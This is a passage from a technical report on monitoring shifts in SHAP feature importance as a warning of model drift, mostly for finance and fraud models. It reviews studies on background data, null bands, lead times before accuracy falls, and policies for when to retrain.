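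SHAP software that takes correlation into account is another partial remedy. For the model with coefficients 2 and 0, at a point where both features equal 1, it gives SHAP values of 1.02 and 0.98 instead of 2 and 0. If a refit reverses the coefficients, the ranking still flips, but each value moves by only 0.04. The drawback is that a feature the model ignores receives almost half the credit.

### Background data

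SHAP measures each prediction against a background, a set of observations used to estimate what the model would predict without knowing the features. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how the choice of background changes SHAP values, using a model that adds up four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the background is all zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it consists of 100 random points between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The fourth input's contribution goes from the largest to the smallest in magnitude, although the model and the prediction are the same.

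An analyst who updates the background each month can therefore create attribution drift. In the report's earlier two-feature model, a yield-curve slope of −0.5 has an importance of 0.40 when the background slope averages 1.5. If the curve has been inverted for a year and the analyst uses that year as the background, the average slope is −0.4 and the importance falls to 0.02.

Drawing a new random background also adds noise, though usually less than retraining does. Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed neural network 20 times with different backgrounds of 50 observations, and 11% of the feature pairs were unstable. That share fell to 4% with backgrounds of 200 observations, compared with 87% when the network was retrained.

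Explanations of individual predictions can be more sensitive. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of repeated explanations on two datasets, but in only 70% on a third, a credit dataset, with random backgrounds of 100 observations. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as large a background as possible, even the whole training set. For monitoring, the background should also stay the same from month to month.

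### Revised data and in-sample importance

Government statisticians revise many economic series after their first release. *Forecasting in the Fog* tests how much this matters by training the same random forest on US data as first published and as later revised. The model forecasts consumer price inflation three months ahead from nine features, including current inflation as measured by the consumer price index (CPI) and by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index.

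| | First-release data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of CPI inflation | 0.834 | 0.223 |
| Importance of PCE inflation | 0.039 | 0.778 |
| Sum of the two | 0.873 | 1.001 |
| Typical forecast error (points) | 0.917 | 0.896 |

PCE inflation became twenty times as important, rising from sixth place to first, while the forecast error barely changed (p = 0.56). The paper concludes that the model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely an artifact of hindsight. But the combined importance of PCE inflation and another measure of nearly the same thing rose by only 15%, so most of PCE inflation's gain was matched by a loss in the other measure.

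The revisions also look too large. The paper reports a standard deviation of 3.18 percentage points for revisions to annual PCE inflation, and a largest revision of 15.1 points for annual GDP growth. A change of base year could explain both, because dividing a level on the new base by a level from twelve months earlier on the old base gives a false growth rate. Moving the base year forward lowers the PCE index and raises real GDP, which would explain why the first-release growth rates are on average too low for PCE inflation and too high for GDP. The CPI kept the same base throughout, and its revisions average only 0.001 points.

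If this is the cause, the feature was corrupted, ignoring it was correct, and the result is not evidence that real-time PCE data are uninformative. Monitoring importance could still mislead, since a change in data processing could move a feature from sixth place to first without a change in the economy.

The same paper shows how far importance on the training data (in-sample) can differ from importance on out-of-sample forecasts. With first-release data, payroll growth had an importance of 0.655 in-sample and 0.332 out-of-sample. For the unemployment rate, the figures were 0.025 and 0.107. A monitor that compares importance on live forecasts with a baseline from the training data could therefore show, in its first month of use, that the importance of payroll growth had halved.

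### Twenty-one months of card fraud

A 2026 audit of a fraud model separates changes in a frozen model from those in a retrained one. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, used synthetic card transactions and describes the audit as exploratory. The frozen model trained on the first three months of data, while the other was refitted every month on all data so far. For each of the next 21 months, Wu calculated normalised feature importance and measured its Jensen–Shannon distance from the month before. For importance profiles p and q with average m, this distance is

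√( ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ) )

The distance between two importance profiles is zero if they are identical. With two equally important features, a distance of 0.012 means that about 1.7% of total importance has moved from one to the other, and a distance of 0.074 means about 10%.

| Transactions explained | Frozen model | Retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| The 1% with the highest fraud scores | 0.043 | 0.061 |
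| Fraud only | 0.057 | 0.074 |

Retraining tripled the average distance for all transactions. The increase reflects both what the model learned from new data and the noise of refitting, and the audit has no confidence bands that could separate the two.

Even the frozen model's distance of 0.012 is mostly sampling noise. Wu calculated importance from up to 2,000 randomly chosen transactions a month, then repeated the calculation with other limits. The distance was 0.017 with a limit of 1,000 and 0.009 with a limit of 5,000. If the squared distance is the sum of a fixed part and a part inversely proportional to the sample size, these figures imply that the real monthly movement was only about 0.005.

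The larger distances for fraud show how average importance can hide changes within a small group. Fraud makes up about half a percent of the transactions, so a model could treat fraud cases quite differently from one month to the next with little effect on overall importance. A stock-return model could likewise change how it treats distressed companies while average importance across all stocks stays the same.

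But sample size explains part of this gap too, because there were only about 400 fraud cases a month. By the same calculation, a sample of 400 ordinary transactions would show a distance of about 0.026 for the frozen model, nearly half the 0.057 for fraud. Wu points out that fraud moved more than three times as much as all transactions at every sampling limit, but even the smallest limit was 1,000. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of fraudulent and ordinary transactions.

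### Building a null band

The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold depends on sample size, because smaller samples are noisier. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran input monitors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. A common alarm, set to go off when the population stability index exceeds 0.2, went off on all 30 days with 50 observations a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and never with 300. A fixed threshold for changes in feature importance also has a false-alarm rate that depends on sample size.

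The alternative is to measure how much importance moves when nothing has changed, and raise an alarm only for larger movements. The range of ordinary movements is the null band. An analyst could build one as follows:

1. Keep a frozen model next to the retrained one, and explain both with the same fixed background.
2. Choose a reference period, and put features that were highly correlated in that period into groups.
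3. Create artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive months from the reference period at random, with replacement, and joining them together.
4. Run the actual retraining schedule on each artificial history with a new random seed, and record how much each group's importance changes from month to month.
5. Take the range that contains 95% of these changes as the null band for the retrained model. For the frozen model, use the changes in its importance on the same histories, without refitting.
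6. Compare the real changes with the bands, after correcting for the number of groups.

The block bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive months, which preserves the way volatility and other conditions persist from one month to the next. Drawing single months would destroy this persistence and usually make the band too narrow. In a model of many stocks, each block should contain all the stocks in those months, because they share the same shocks. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) also describes the stationary bootstrap, a version with random block lengths.

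Attolico used a block bootstrap for the confidence intervals in the Singapore study, recalculating importance on each of typically 1,000 resamples. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) likewise recommends refitting or updating tree models on every resample. Resampling only one model's existing predictions would leave out the noise from refitting, which was the larger source of noise in most of the experiments above.

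The fourth step runs the whole retraining schedule because successive training windows overlap. Two 60-month windows that start a month apart share 59 months, so chance alone makes their feature importances differ much less than it would if the samples were independent. If importance behaved like a simple average over the window, a band based on independent samples would be nearly eight times too wide for monthly changes, and the monitor would miss most real shifts.

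The procedure can be slow. A thousand artificial histories with 60 refits each require training 60,000 models. At 69 seconds per model, the typical time in Wu's study, that would take 48 days on one laptop, though models of monthly data usually train much faster.

Correlated features can be grouped so that credit shifting between them doesn't look like a change in importance. The analyst adds the SHAP values within each group before taking the absolute value, so a transfer from one feature to another cancels out. In the example with two nearly identical features, the group's importance is about 1.6 in every row of the table. The grouped Shapley values that Chen and colleagues calculated also avoid dividing credit within a group. The groups must stay fixed, because correlations often rise in a crisis and regrouping would itself change the results.

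The last step corrects for multiple tests. Testing 30 features at the 5% level produces an average of 1.5 false alarms a month. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.17% per feature, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a month, or about one month in 20. Measuring probabilities this small takes at least 600 artificial histories.

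A stricter level misses more real changes. Testing eight groups instead of 30 features helps by raising the level for each test to 0.63%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags every test up to that point. This limits the expected share of alarms that are false, while Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm.

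*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared one frozen model of online payment fraud with four retrained on later periods. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct its concept-shift tests for multiple comparisons. In each later period, more than half of the 376 features had changed significantly, but the tests found no concept shift. The top five features' share of the frozen model's importance fell only from 18% to 17%, by a measure other than SHAP. The tests used 200 random permutations to simulate the absence of change, too few for a Bonferroni correction over 30 features.

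Comparing the two models narrows the cause of an alarm, because only a change in the inputs can move the frozen model's importance out of its band. If only the retrained model's importance leaves its band, the relation may have changed, but a different mix of data in the training window can produce the same result. If the retrained model's importance stays within a wide band, that is weak evidence of stability. In the earlier example with fifty years of monthly returns, the combined coefficient of 2 had a standard error of 1.15. The band for the difference between two such independent estimates is about ±3.2, so the coefficient could fall from 2 to zero without triggering an alarm. A model of thousands of stocks would have a narrower band for momentum, which differs between stocks, but not necessarily for the yield-curve slope, which has only one value a month.

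## Whether importance moves before accuracy falls

A model's explanations can change before its predictions get worse. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on networks, not markets, and there the explanations changed early only when the drift was gradual. In a retrained model, a change in the relation between features and outcomes moves importance only after the forecasts have begun to get worse.

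### Lead time

An attribution monitor detects a change if it raises an alarm at all. It gives forewarning only if the alarm comes before the model starts to fail. The lead time measures the difference:

lead time = date of harm − date of alarm

If the model starts to fail in August, an alarm in March gives a lead time of five months, and an alarm in October gives a lead time of minus two months.

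An alarm can still be useful when its lead time is negative. Suppose a lender's model starts to fail in January and the monitor raises an alarm in April, giving a lead time of minus three months. The alarm comes too late to prevent the first bad loans, but nine months before the first one-year outcomes could reveal the failure.

A fair test also has to include periods in which nothing goes wrong, because even a monitor that raises an alarm every month will have a positive lead time before any failure.

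*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), an early description of the Amazon service, states that attribution drift "can provide an early signal of potential degradation in model accuracy". In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) point out that earlier studies examined whether attributions change, but not whether they change before performance falls. They designed an experiment to measure the lead time.

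### A frozen classifier on changing graphs

The model in the main experiment classifies artificial graphs as positive or negative. Each graph has 25 points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). A positive graph contains a dense cluster of edges in one or both of two places, here called structures A and B. About 35% of positive graphs contain only B, so the model can learn to recognise a positive graph without A.

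Each run lasts 130 steps, with 64 new graphs per step. Szandala and Raczkowski train the classifier on the first 22 steps, use the next 23 for calibration, and then leave the model frozen. Drift begins at step 55 and reaches full strength at step 115. They run each kind of drift 30 times with different random seeds, and registered their predictions for six kinds beforehand.

A second network explains the classifier by weighting each edge from 0 to 1 by its importance to the prediction. An edge has no fixed identity, unlike a column in a table of market data, because nodes come and go. Renumbering the nodes changed a simple measure of attribution drift by 0.69 even though the graphs were the same. Szandala and Raczkowski therefore group edges by how many connections the nodes at each end have, which reduces that change to zero.

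They monitor two signals. The loss signal rises when the edge types that mattered most during the reference period lose weight. The redistribution signal rises when weight moves between edge types.

### Conformal coverage as the measure of harm

Szandala and Raczkowski define harm as a loss of conformal coverage. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible labels, built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. With 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

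1. For each calibration case, the analyst calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. The analyst takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
3. For a new case, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A case with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets one label, and a case with 60% and 40% gets both. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of sets that actually contain the true label.

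Coverage is a stricter measure than accuracy. The median threshold in the experiment was 0.018, so a label needed a probability of at least 98.2% to enter the set. Coverage could therefore fail while the classifier still gave the right answer with 95% confidence.

The same type of detector determines when the alarm and the harm are each recorded. At each step, it adds the signal's rise above its normal level, minus a tolerance, to a running total, and it reports a change when the total passes a threshold. With the settings used for the loss signal, the detector takes about eight steps to report a rise of 3.5 standard deviations. The lead time is therefore the time between two detections, either of which can come later than the underlying change.

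### Leads and failures

The table gives the median lead in steps. A negative figure means that the alarm came after coverage had failed.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Loss signal | Runs with a positive lead | Either signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | A gradually loses edges | +9.0 | 70% | +14.5 |
| Removal | A's nodes disappear | +13.0 | 93% | +13.0 |
| Mixed | A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear | +8.0 | 70% | +8.0 |
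| Rewiring | A's edges run through new nodes instead | −14.0 | 7% | +8.5 |
| Knockout | A and B collapse together | −1.0 | 3% | 0.0 |
| Harmless | Irrelevant edges appear | No alarms | – | 1 alarm in 10 new runs |
| Covariate shift | Edges become more common throughout the graph | No alarms | – | Alarms in 29 of 30 runs |

With the loss signal alone, five of the six registered predictions held. The prediction for rewiring failed because the new edges joined nodes with about as many connections as those the old edges had joined, so the gain in weight hid the loss. Szandala and Raczkowski added the redistribution signal after seeing this result, and they describe rewiring as a recovered failure, not a confirmed prediction. Covariate shift was an additional control, in which they expected the monitor to miss the harm.

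They treat the knockout as evidence that the monitor is not simply a faster detector, since a faster detector should still have had a lead. But coverage typically failed two steps after a knockout began, so even a much faster detector could have had a lead of only about two steps.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.79 between the lead and the time from the start of the drift to the loss of coverage. Part of this correlation is automatic because both quantities depend on the date coverage was lost. If the alarm date varied as much as that date but independently of it, the correlation would still be about 0.7.

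Monitoring the inputs also gave early warning. All monitors were set to raise no alarms in the harmless runs. Across all five harmful kinds of drift in the registered set, a monitor that tracked the number of connections per node had a median lead of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the loss signal and 5 for the two signals combined. This monitor also raised an alarm in every covariate-shift run.

Part of the loss signal's lead also comes from the inputs, because its standard version responds directly when important edges disappear. Adjusting for the current number of edges removes that direct effect, and it cut the lead under node removal from 13.0 to 6.5 steps. The signal's advantage is that its alarms are more specific to the parts of the graph that the model relies on.

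### The fallback condition

Szandala and Raczkowski argue that a model's explanation can change before its accuracy falls if the model has a fallback, a second source of information that is sufficient for the prediction. Suppose a credit model predicts default, coded as 1, if a company has high debt or if its bonds yield much more than government bonds (a wide spread). The SHAP values below are relative to a company with neither warning sign.

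| Warning signs | Prediction | SHAP value of debt | SHAP value of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and wide spread | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wide spread only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, failing companies have both high reported debt and wide credit spreads. Then they learn to keep debt off their balance sheets, and the model identifies them by their spreads alone. Its predictions are still right, but its SHAP values have changed. If a central bank later buys corporate bonds and narrows the spreads, the model starts to miss defaults. The lead is the time between the change in SHAP values and the fall in accuracy. A model that used only debt would have no lead, because its SHAP values would change in the same month as its predictions.

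To test this explanation, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted structure A from the reference graphs and measured each frozen model's accuracy. Of the 30 models, 18 stayed above the preregistered threshold of 96% accuracy. These models had a median lead of 29.0 steps under node removal, 20.5 under thinning and 14.0 under mixed drift. For the other 12, the median lead was −3.5 steps, and fewer than half of the runs had a positive lead. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the knockout, because the models faced the same drift and differed in whether they had a fallback.

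The drift schedule also makes it easier for importance to move first, because A erodes from step 55 to step 79 and B starts to erode only at step 91. Even so, coverage under thinning, removal and mixed drift failed in the median run by step 90, while B was still intact. Losing A apparently made many models less confident, so B only partly replaced it.

An analyst can check for a fallback before deployment, but the check requires outcomes and a guess about which information source will fail. The lead may also depend on the explanation method. A gradient-based method reproduced the lead, with a median of 22.0 steps in ten runs. A method based on whether deleting an edge changes the prediction had a median lead of −7.0 and no positive leads. The tests did not include SHAP.

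### Bitcoin transactions and a market shutdown

Szandala and Raczkowski also applied the monitor to the Elliptic dataset, a network of Bitcoin transactions with labels for licit and illicit ones. Each input is a transaction and its neighbours up to two links away.

In one test, they added drift to the real data in two stages. They first removed the best-connected neighbour from a growing share of the inputs, then made illicit transactions resemble licit ones by copying features from the licit ones. The loss signal raised an alarm during the first stage in all 15 runs. The detector also registered a loss of accuracy in 14 runs, and the alarm came first in 13 of those. The median lead was 27 steps (95% confidence interval 23 to 30).

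They had planned to measure harm by the coverage of illicit transactions, but the threshold for that class was 0.99 or higher in 14 runs. Almost every prediction set then included the label "illicit", so coverage stayed high even though the sets gave an analyst almost no information.

The loss signal raised no alarms in 15 control runs without drift, while the input monitors and the redistribution signal each raised two or three. This difference could be due to chance, since zero alarms in 15 runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%. The other monitors also had slightly longer leads of 30 to 32 steps.

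The 27-step lead largely reflects the schedule that Szandala and Raczkowski chose, because the alarm responded to the first stage, the loss of well-connected neighbours, and the harm came from the second, the copied features. The control runs contained neither stage, so they do not show how often the first would occur in practice without the second. If that happened often, many of these early warnings would be false alarms.

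The dataset also contains a real disruption, the closure of a darknet market at time step 43. Szandala and Raczkowski trained the model on steps 1 to 12, calibrated it on steps 13 to 25, and monitored it from step 26. In all 15 runs, none of the signals that work without outcomes raised an alarm before or at the closure. After the closure, with a single threshold for both classes, coverage of illicit transactions fell to 8%, while overall coverage rose to 93% because most transactions are licit.

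Szandala and Raczkowski classify the closure as a sudden event, for which their theory predicts no early warning. But with a separate threshold for each class, the coverage of illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of 15 runs, a median of three steps before the market closed. The closure cannot have caused losses that came before it. The model may have been deteriorating gradually for other reasons, in which case the monitor failed to detect the kind of change it was meant to detect. They state that early warning of natural, gradual harm remains untested.

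### Covariate shift in graphs and tables

In the covariate-shift runs, the share of possible background edges present in each graph rose from 6% to 10%, while A and B stayed the same. Coverage failed in all 30 runs, but the loss signal never raised an alarm because it tracks only the edge types that mattered during the reference period, and those had lost no weight. The extra edges could still change the classifier's output because it adds up information from every node.

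Mougan and colleagues prove that two observations with different predictions must differ in at least one SHAP value, so the SHAP values could not all have stayed the same in this situation. The edge weights have no such link to the prediction. A method that uses the full distribution of SHAP values, such as the explanation-shift detector, can therefore detect covariate shift that does not appear in the loss signal.

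Summaries of SHAP values can still fail to show the change. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the features of frozen random forests and boosted trees, then compared the most important features before and after. On a synthetic dataset, the forest's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features and their order stayed the same. The same was true of boosted trees trained on consumer spending data, whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

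They also tested a real economic disruption, the pandemic, by training models on consumer spending data from 2017–2019 and applying them to 2020. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.85, with no change in its five most important features. The boosted trees' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and two of their three most important features swapped places.

Zafar and colleagues attribute the stable results to SHAP's focus on individual predictions. A simpler explanation is that their two stability scores compare only which features rank highest and in what order, so the scores can stay the same while the SHAP values change. Where the AUC fell, the predictions had changed, so the SHAP values must have changed too. In one case they found that the average SHAP values of the top five features stayed the same, but the AUC had barely moved, from 87.00% to 86.99%. Their proposed framework, which adds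 several other monitors, flagged all 22 cases for an audit, including that one. All 22 cases had drift, so the framework's false-alarm rate is unknown.

Ozechi's frozen fraud model is a similar case with a different measure of importance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the four later periods, while the top five features' combined share of importance barely changed. The lower fraud rate may explain part of the loss, because when fraud is rarer, a smaller share of alerts is correct even if the model is equally good. The combined share also can't show whether different features have entered the top five.

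None of these experiments on tabular data measured lead time, because they compared periods or datasets without dating the first alarm and the first loss of accuracy.

### From graphs to market forecasts

The graph results suggest that feature importance might give early warning of slow market changes, such as the decay of a published predictor, if the model has other features that contain the same information. Early warning is less likely in a crisis, because features that substitute for each other in normal times are often correlated, and a common shock can make them fail together, as in the knockout.

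Even without a fallback, a forecasting model's feature importance can move before its accuracy falls if its features drift towards values for which the model is wrong. In the two-feature model from the start of the report, suppose again that expected returns stop falling once the yield-curve slope drops below −0.5. If the slope falls from 1.5 by 0.1 a month, the slope's SHAP value falls by 0.02 a month, but the model remains accurate for the first 20 months. An importance alarm during that time would be an early warning. Monitoring the slope itself would give the same warning, and both would be false alarms if the slope stopped at −0.4.

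The lead times in the experiment do not apply to return models. A step in the experiment is a batch of 64 separate graphs, not a month, and the classifiers were about 99% accurate before the drift, so a fall in accuracy can be dated to within a few steps. With a monthly R² of 0.5%, it can take years to tell from its errors that a return model has failed, so a lead of a few months would be almost impossible to verify.

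Coverage also means something different for returns, where the prediction set is an interval. Suppose returns are normally distributed and a 90% interval is correct in calm markets. If volatility doubles, the same interval contains only 59% of returns, even if the model forecasts the average return as well as before. Attributions for the average-return forecast could stay the same. An early warning would be less valuable here because the failure shows up quickly. In a month of 21 trading days, about two returns would be expected to fall outside the interval in a calm market, and about nine after volatility doubled.

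### How a rolling window delays the signal

In a retrained model, importance also responds to changes in the relation between features and outcomes, but slowly. Take a regression with one feature, an average feature value of zero and a 60-month rolling window. If the true coefficient changed from β_old to β_new k months ago, the fitted coefficient is on average

β̂ = w · β_new + (1 − w) · β_old

w = kσ²_new / (kσ²_new + (60 − k)σ²_old)

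Here σ² is the variance of the feature before or after the change. If the variance stays the same, w is k/60, so the coefficient is only halfway to its new value after 30 months, as in the earlier sign-flip example. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the equivalent example for a mean, where a 500-observation window with a break at its midpoint produces an estimate halfway between the old and new means.

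NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* puts the 2007–09 recession at 18 months, the 2020 recession at two, and the average since 1945 at 10.3. The table shows how far the coefficient would move in that time. If the feature varies more in a crisis, the crisis months have more influence on the fit.

| Feature's standard deviation in the crisis | Months to halfway | After 2 months | After 10 months | After 18 months |
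|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 30 | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| Twice as large | 12 | 12% | 44% | 63% |
| Three times as large | 6 | 24% | 64% | 79% |

An alarm that requires the coefficient to move a quarter of the way to its new value takes 15 months to trigger if the feature's variance stays the same, and about five months if its standard deviation doubles. Only three of the twelve recessions in the NBER's average since 1945 lasted at least 15 months. The 2020 recession would have ended before the alarm in either case.

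Volatile returns, unlike volatile features, make the fitted coefficient noisier without, on average, moving it towards its new value any faster. As Vansteenberghe (2026) notes in *Quantitative methods in finance*, least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so an error ten times as large counts 100 times as much. A few extreme months can therefore shift the coefficient a long way even if the true relation has not changed.

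Forecasters sometimes deliberately reduce the influence of such months. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) reports that Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri recognised that extreme pandemic data distort models that forecast several economic series together, and proposed allowing for much larger shocks in those months. This protects the estimates from outliers, but a real change in the relation then takes longer to appear in the coefficients.

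Under pure concept shift, a retrained model's feature importance cannot change before the rise in error can be measured, whatever the training window. The coefficient begins to move only once the analyst has outcomes from the new relation, and the analyst can use those same outcomes to calculate the error.

Comparing successive windows also makes poor use of those outcomes. The difference between the current coefficient and the one from before the change depends only on the k months that have entered the window and the k months that have left it. With equal feature variance, the noise variance of that comparison is proportional to 2/k. Comparing the new months with the entire old window instead makes the variance proportional to 1/k + 1/60. After ten months, these figures are 0.20 and 0.12.

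The rolling window also makes the signal last too long. If the old relation returns at the end of an 18-month recession, all 18 recession months stay in the window for another 42 months. With equal variance, the coefficient remains 30% of the way to its recession value throughout that time.

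## Whether an importance alarm improves decisions about retraining

An analyst can retrain a model on a schedule, when a rise in its errors triggers an alarm, or when a change in its feature importance triggers one. A fair test of the importance alarm would run all three policies with the same model on the same data, then compare accuracy and cost. No known study has done this for market forecasts. The nearest experiments, on network attacks and retail sales, do not separate the alarm's effect from that of the rest of the system.

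### An error alarm, step by step

The Page–Hinkley test, a standard error-based detector, adds up small excess errors, so it can catch a decline that no single forecast reveals. Its simplest relative, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), works like the detector in the graph experiment. For an error eₜ, a normal error level μ₀ and a tolerance k, the running total after each outcome is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ − μ₀ − k)

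Suppose a volatility model's error normally averages 1.0, the tolerance is 0.2 and the threshold is 2.

| Day | Error | Error minus 1.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +0.7 | 2.1 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off after three days of larger errors, but a single error of 2.0 would not have triggered it. The floor at zero prevents a long run of good forecasts from hiding a later decline. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The Page–Hinkley test differs mainly in that it estimates the normal error from the data so far. For return forecasts, eₜ should again be the model's squared error minus a benchmark's.

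ADWIN, another common detector, keeps a window of recent errors and compares the average error before and after many possible cut points. If the two averages differ by more than expected by chance, it signals a change and drops the older errors.

### Schedules and error alarms

Retraining on a simple schedule is hard to beat. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network traffic and LendingClub loans. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took time to train and deploy. The table shows accuracy after the drift for models that were not updated between retrainings.

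| Data and type of drift | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic, gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic, recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| Loan defaults, all types | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The error threshold wasted most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN triggered too few, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed.

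But the design favours the schedule. The synthetic drift began halfway through the data, so about half of the scheduled retrainings were certain to come after it. A hard cap also hurts alarms more than schedules, and a fund that can refit its model overnight doesn't face one. When the model learned from each new outcome as it arrived, no policy did meaningfully better than never retraining.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) uses simulations that assign a cost to each retraining instead of imposing a cap. A shadow copy of a linear regression updates continuously while the deployed model stays frozen, and an alarm sounds when the shadow's estimates have moved unusually far from the deployed model's. Averaged over the scenarios with drift, the combined cost of retraining and lost accuracy was 32% lower with the alarm than with a tuned schedule.

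This is close to a test of an importance alarm on a retrained model, because a linear model's coefficients largely determine its feature importance. But on average the alarm cost only 2.5% less than a CUSUM alarm on errors, and it cost 5% more when retraining cost very little. Both alarms need outcomes, so neither has the main advantage that advocates claim for attribution monitoring.

The best policy also depends on the forecasting model. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2026) trained a small network to predict from recent errors whether errors were about to rise. They tested it on eight datasets, including daily exchange rates. The table gives the mean squared error for the exchange rates.

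| Forecasting model | Never | Schedule | ADWIN | Learned error alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.0888 | 0.0785 | 0.0844 | 0.0776 |
| iTransformer | 0.0939 | 0.1000 | 0.0923 | 0.1125 |
| TimesNet | 0.1828 | 0.1680 | 0.1702 | 0.1659 |

The learned alarm had the lowest error with DLinear, but with iTransformer its error was 20% higher than without retraining. Across all eight datasets, it had the best average rank with each model.

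To check whether timing was responsible, Kwak and colleagues spread the same number of retrainings evenly over the test period. The alarm did better on seven of the eight datasets. On one of them, however, the error was 0.450 with the alarm, 0.562 with about 17 evenly spaced retrainings, and 0.451 with the study's ordinary schedule of 16. The last two schedules are so similar that their errors should not differ that much, so the comparison is weak evidence that timing matters.

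### Tests on loans and stocks

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested selective retraining on 1.35 million loans. The rule does nothing when the inputs have changed little. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the default probabilities if they have become inaccurate, and after a severe change it retrains the model. Over nine years, the chosen version of the rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers.

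That saving benefits from hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored the rule. They also assumed that one retraining costs as much as five recalibrations. Their other goal was stability, which they measured by how little the model's reliability changed from year to year, so a model that was equally unreliable every year would get a perfect score.

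*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) used an alarm on the inputs to decide when to retrain a model that predicted whether SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, would rise the next day. The alarm triggered 90 retrainings, 2% as many as daily retraining. Log loss, where lower is better, rose only from 0.6984 with daily retraining to 0.7016 with the alarm. However, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693, better than either policy, so the result mainly shows that retraining less often can save money when a model has no skill.

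*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026), a study of flight delays, has a similar problem. It reports that a learned policy updated the model far less often than a fixed schedule and raised the model's F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. But 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30.

### Importance alarms in intrusion detection and retail

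The most direct test of an importance alarm comes from network security. In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) calculate each feature's relative change in importance and average it over the features that rank near the top in either period. In the earlier two-feature example, the slope's importance fell from 0.40 to 0.10 while momentum's stayed at 0.25, so the score would be 0.375, a large change that Amazon's ranking monitor would have missed. A statistical test then checks whether recent scores differ from older ones, and an alarm starts a short period of model updating.

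The system needed outcomes for only 5.4% of the records, whereas two existing systems that update continuously needed all of them. But accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.3% with boosted trees and from 98.9% to 96.6% with random forests, which means the error rate roughly tripled in both cases.

This experiment does not show whether importance was a good trigger, because the systems also differed in how much they updated. A cleaner test would let an error alarm, an input alarm and a schedule each trigger the same small number of updates. In a separate test on frozen models, an input alarm also detected the drift. The saving in labels would also matter less in finance, because returns and defaults become known, if sometimes late, without the hand labeling that security experts must do for attacks.

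DriftGuard, a system for retail sales forecasts, uses SHAP to diagnose a change after other methods have detected it. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026) tested it on daily sales from ten Walmart stores. They altered the sales of a random fifth of the products, for example by cutting demand by 20%. Four detectors monitored the forecast errors, the inputs, unusual patterns in the errors, and a cumulative sum (CUSUM). The system raised an alarm only when at least three detectors agreed.

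This combination found 97.8% of the changes in an average of 4.2 days, while the error detector alone found 92% and took 12 days. The changes had raised the forecast error from 4.8% to 19.2% of sales, and retraining the most affected models reduced it to 5.7%.

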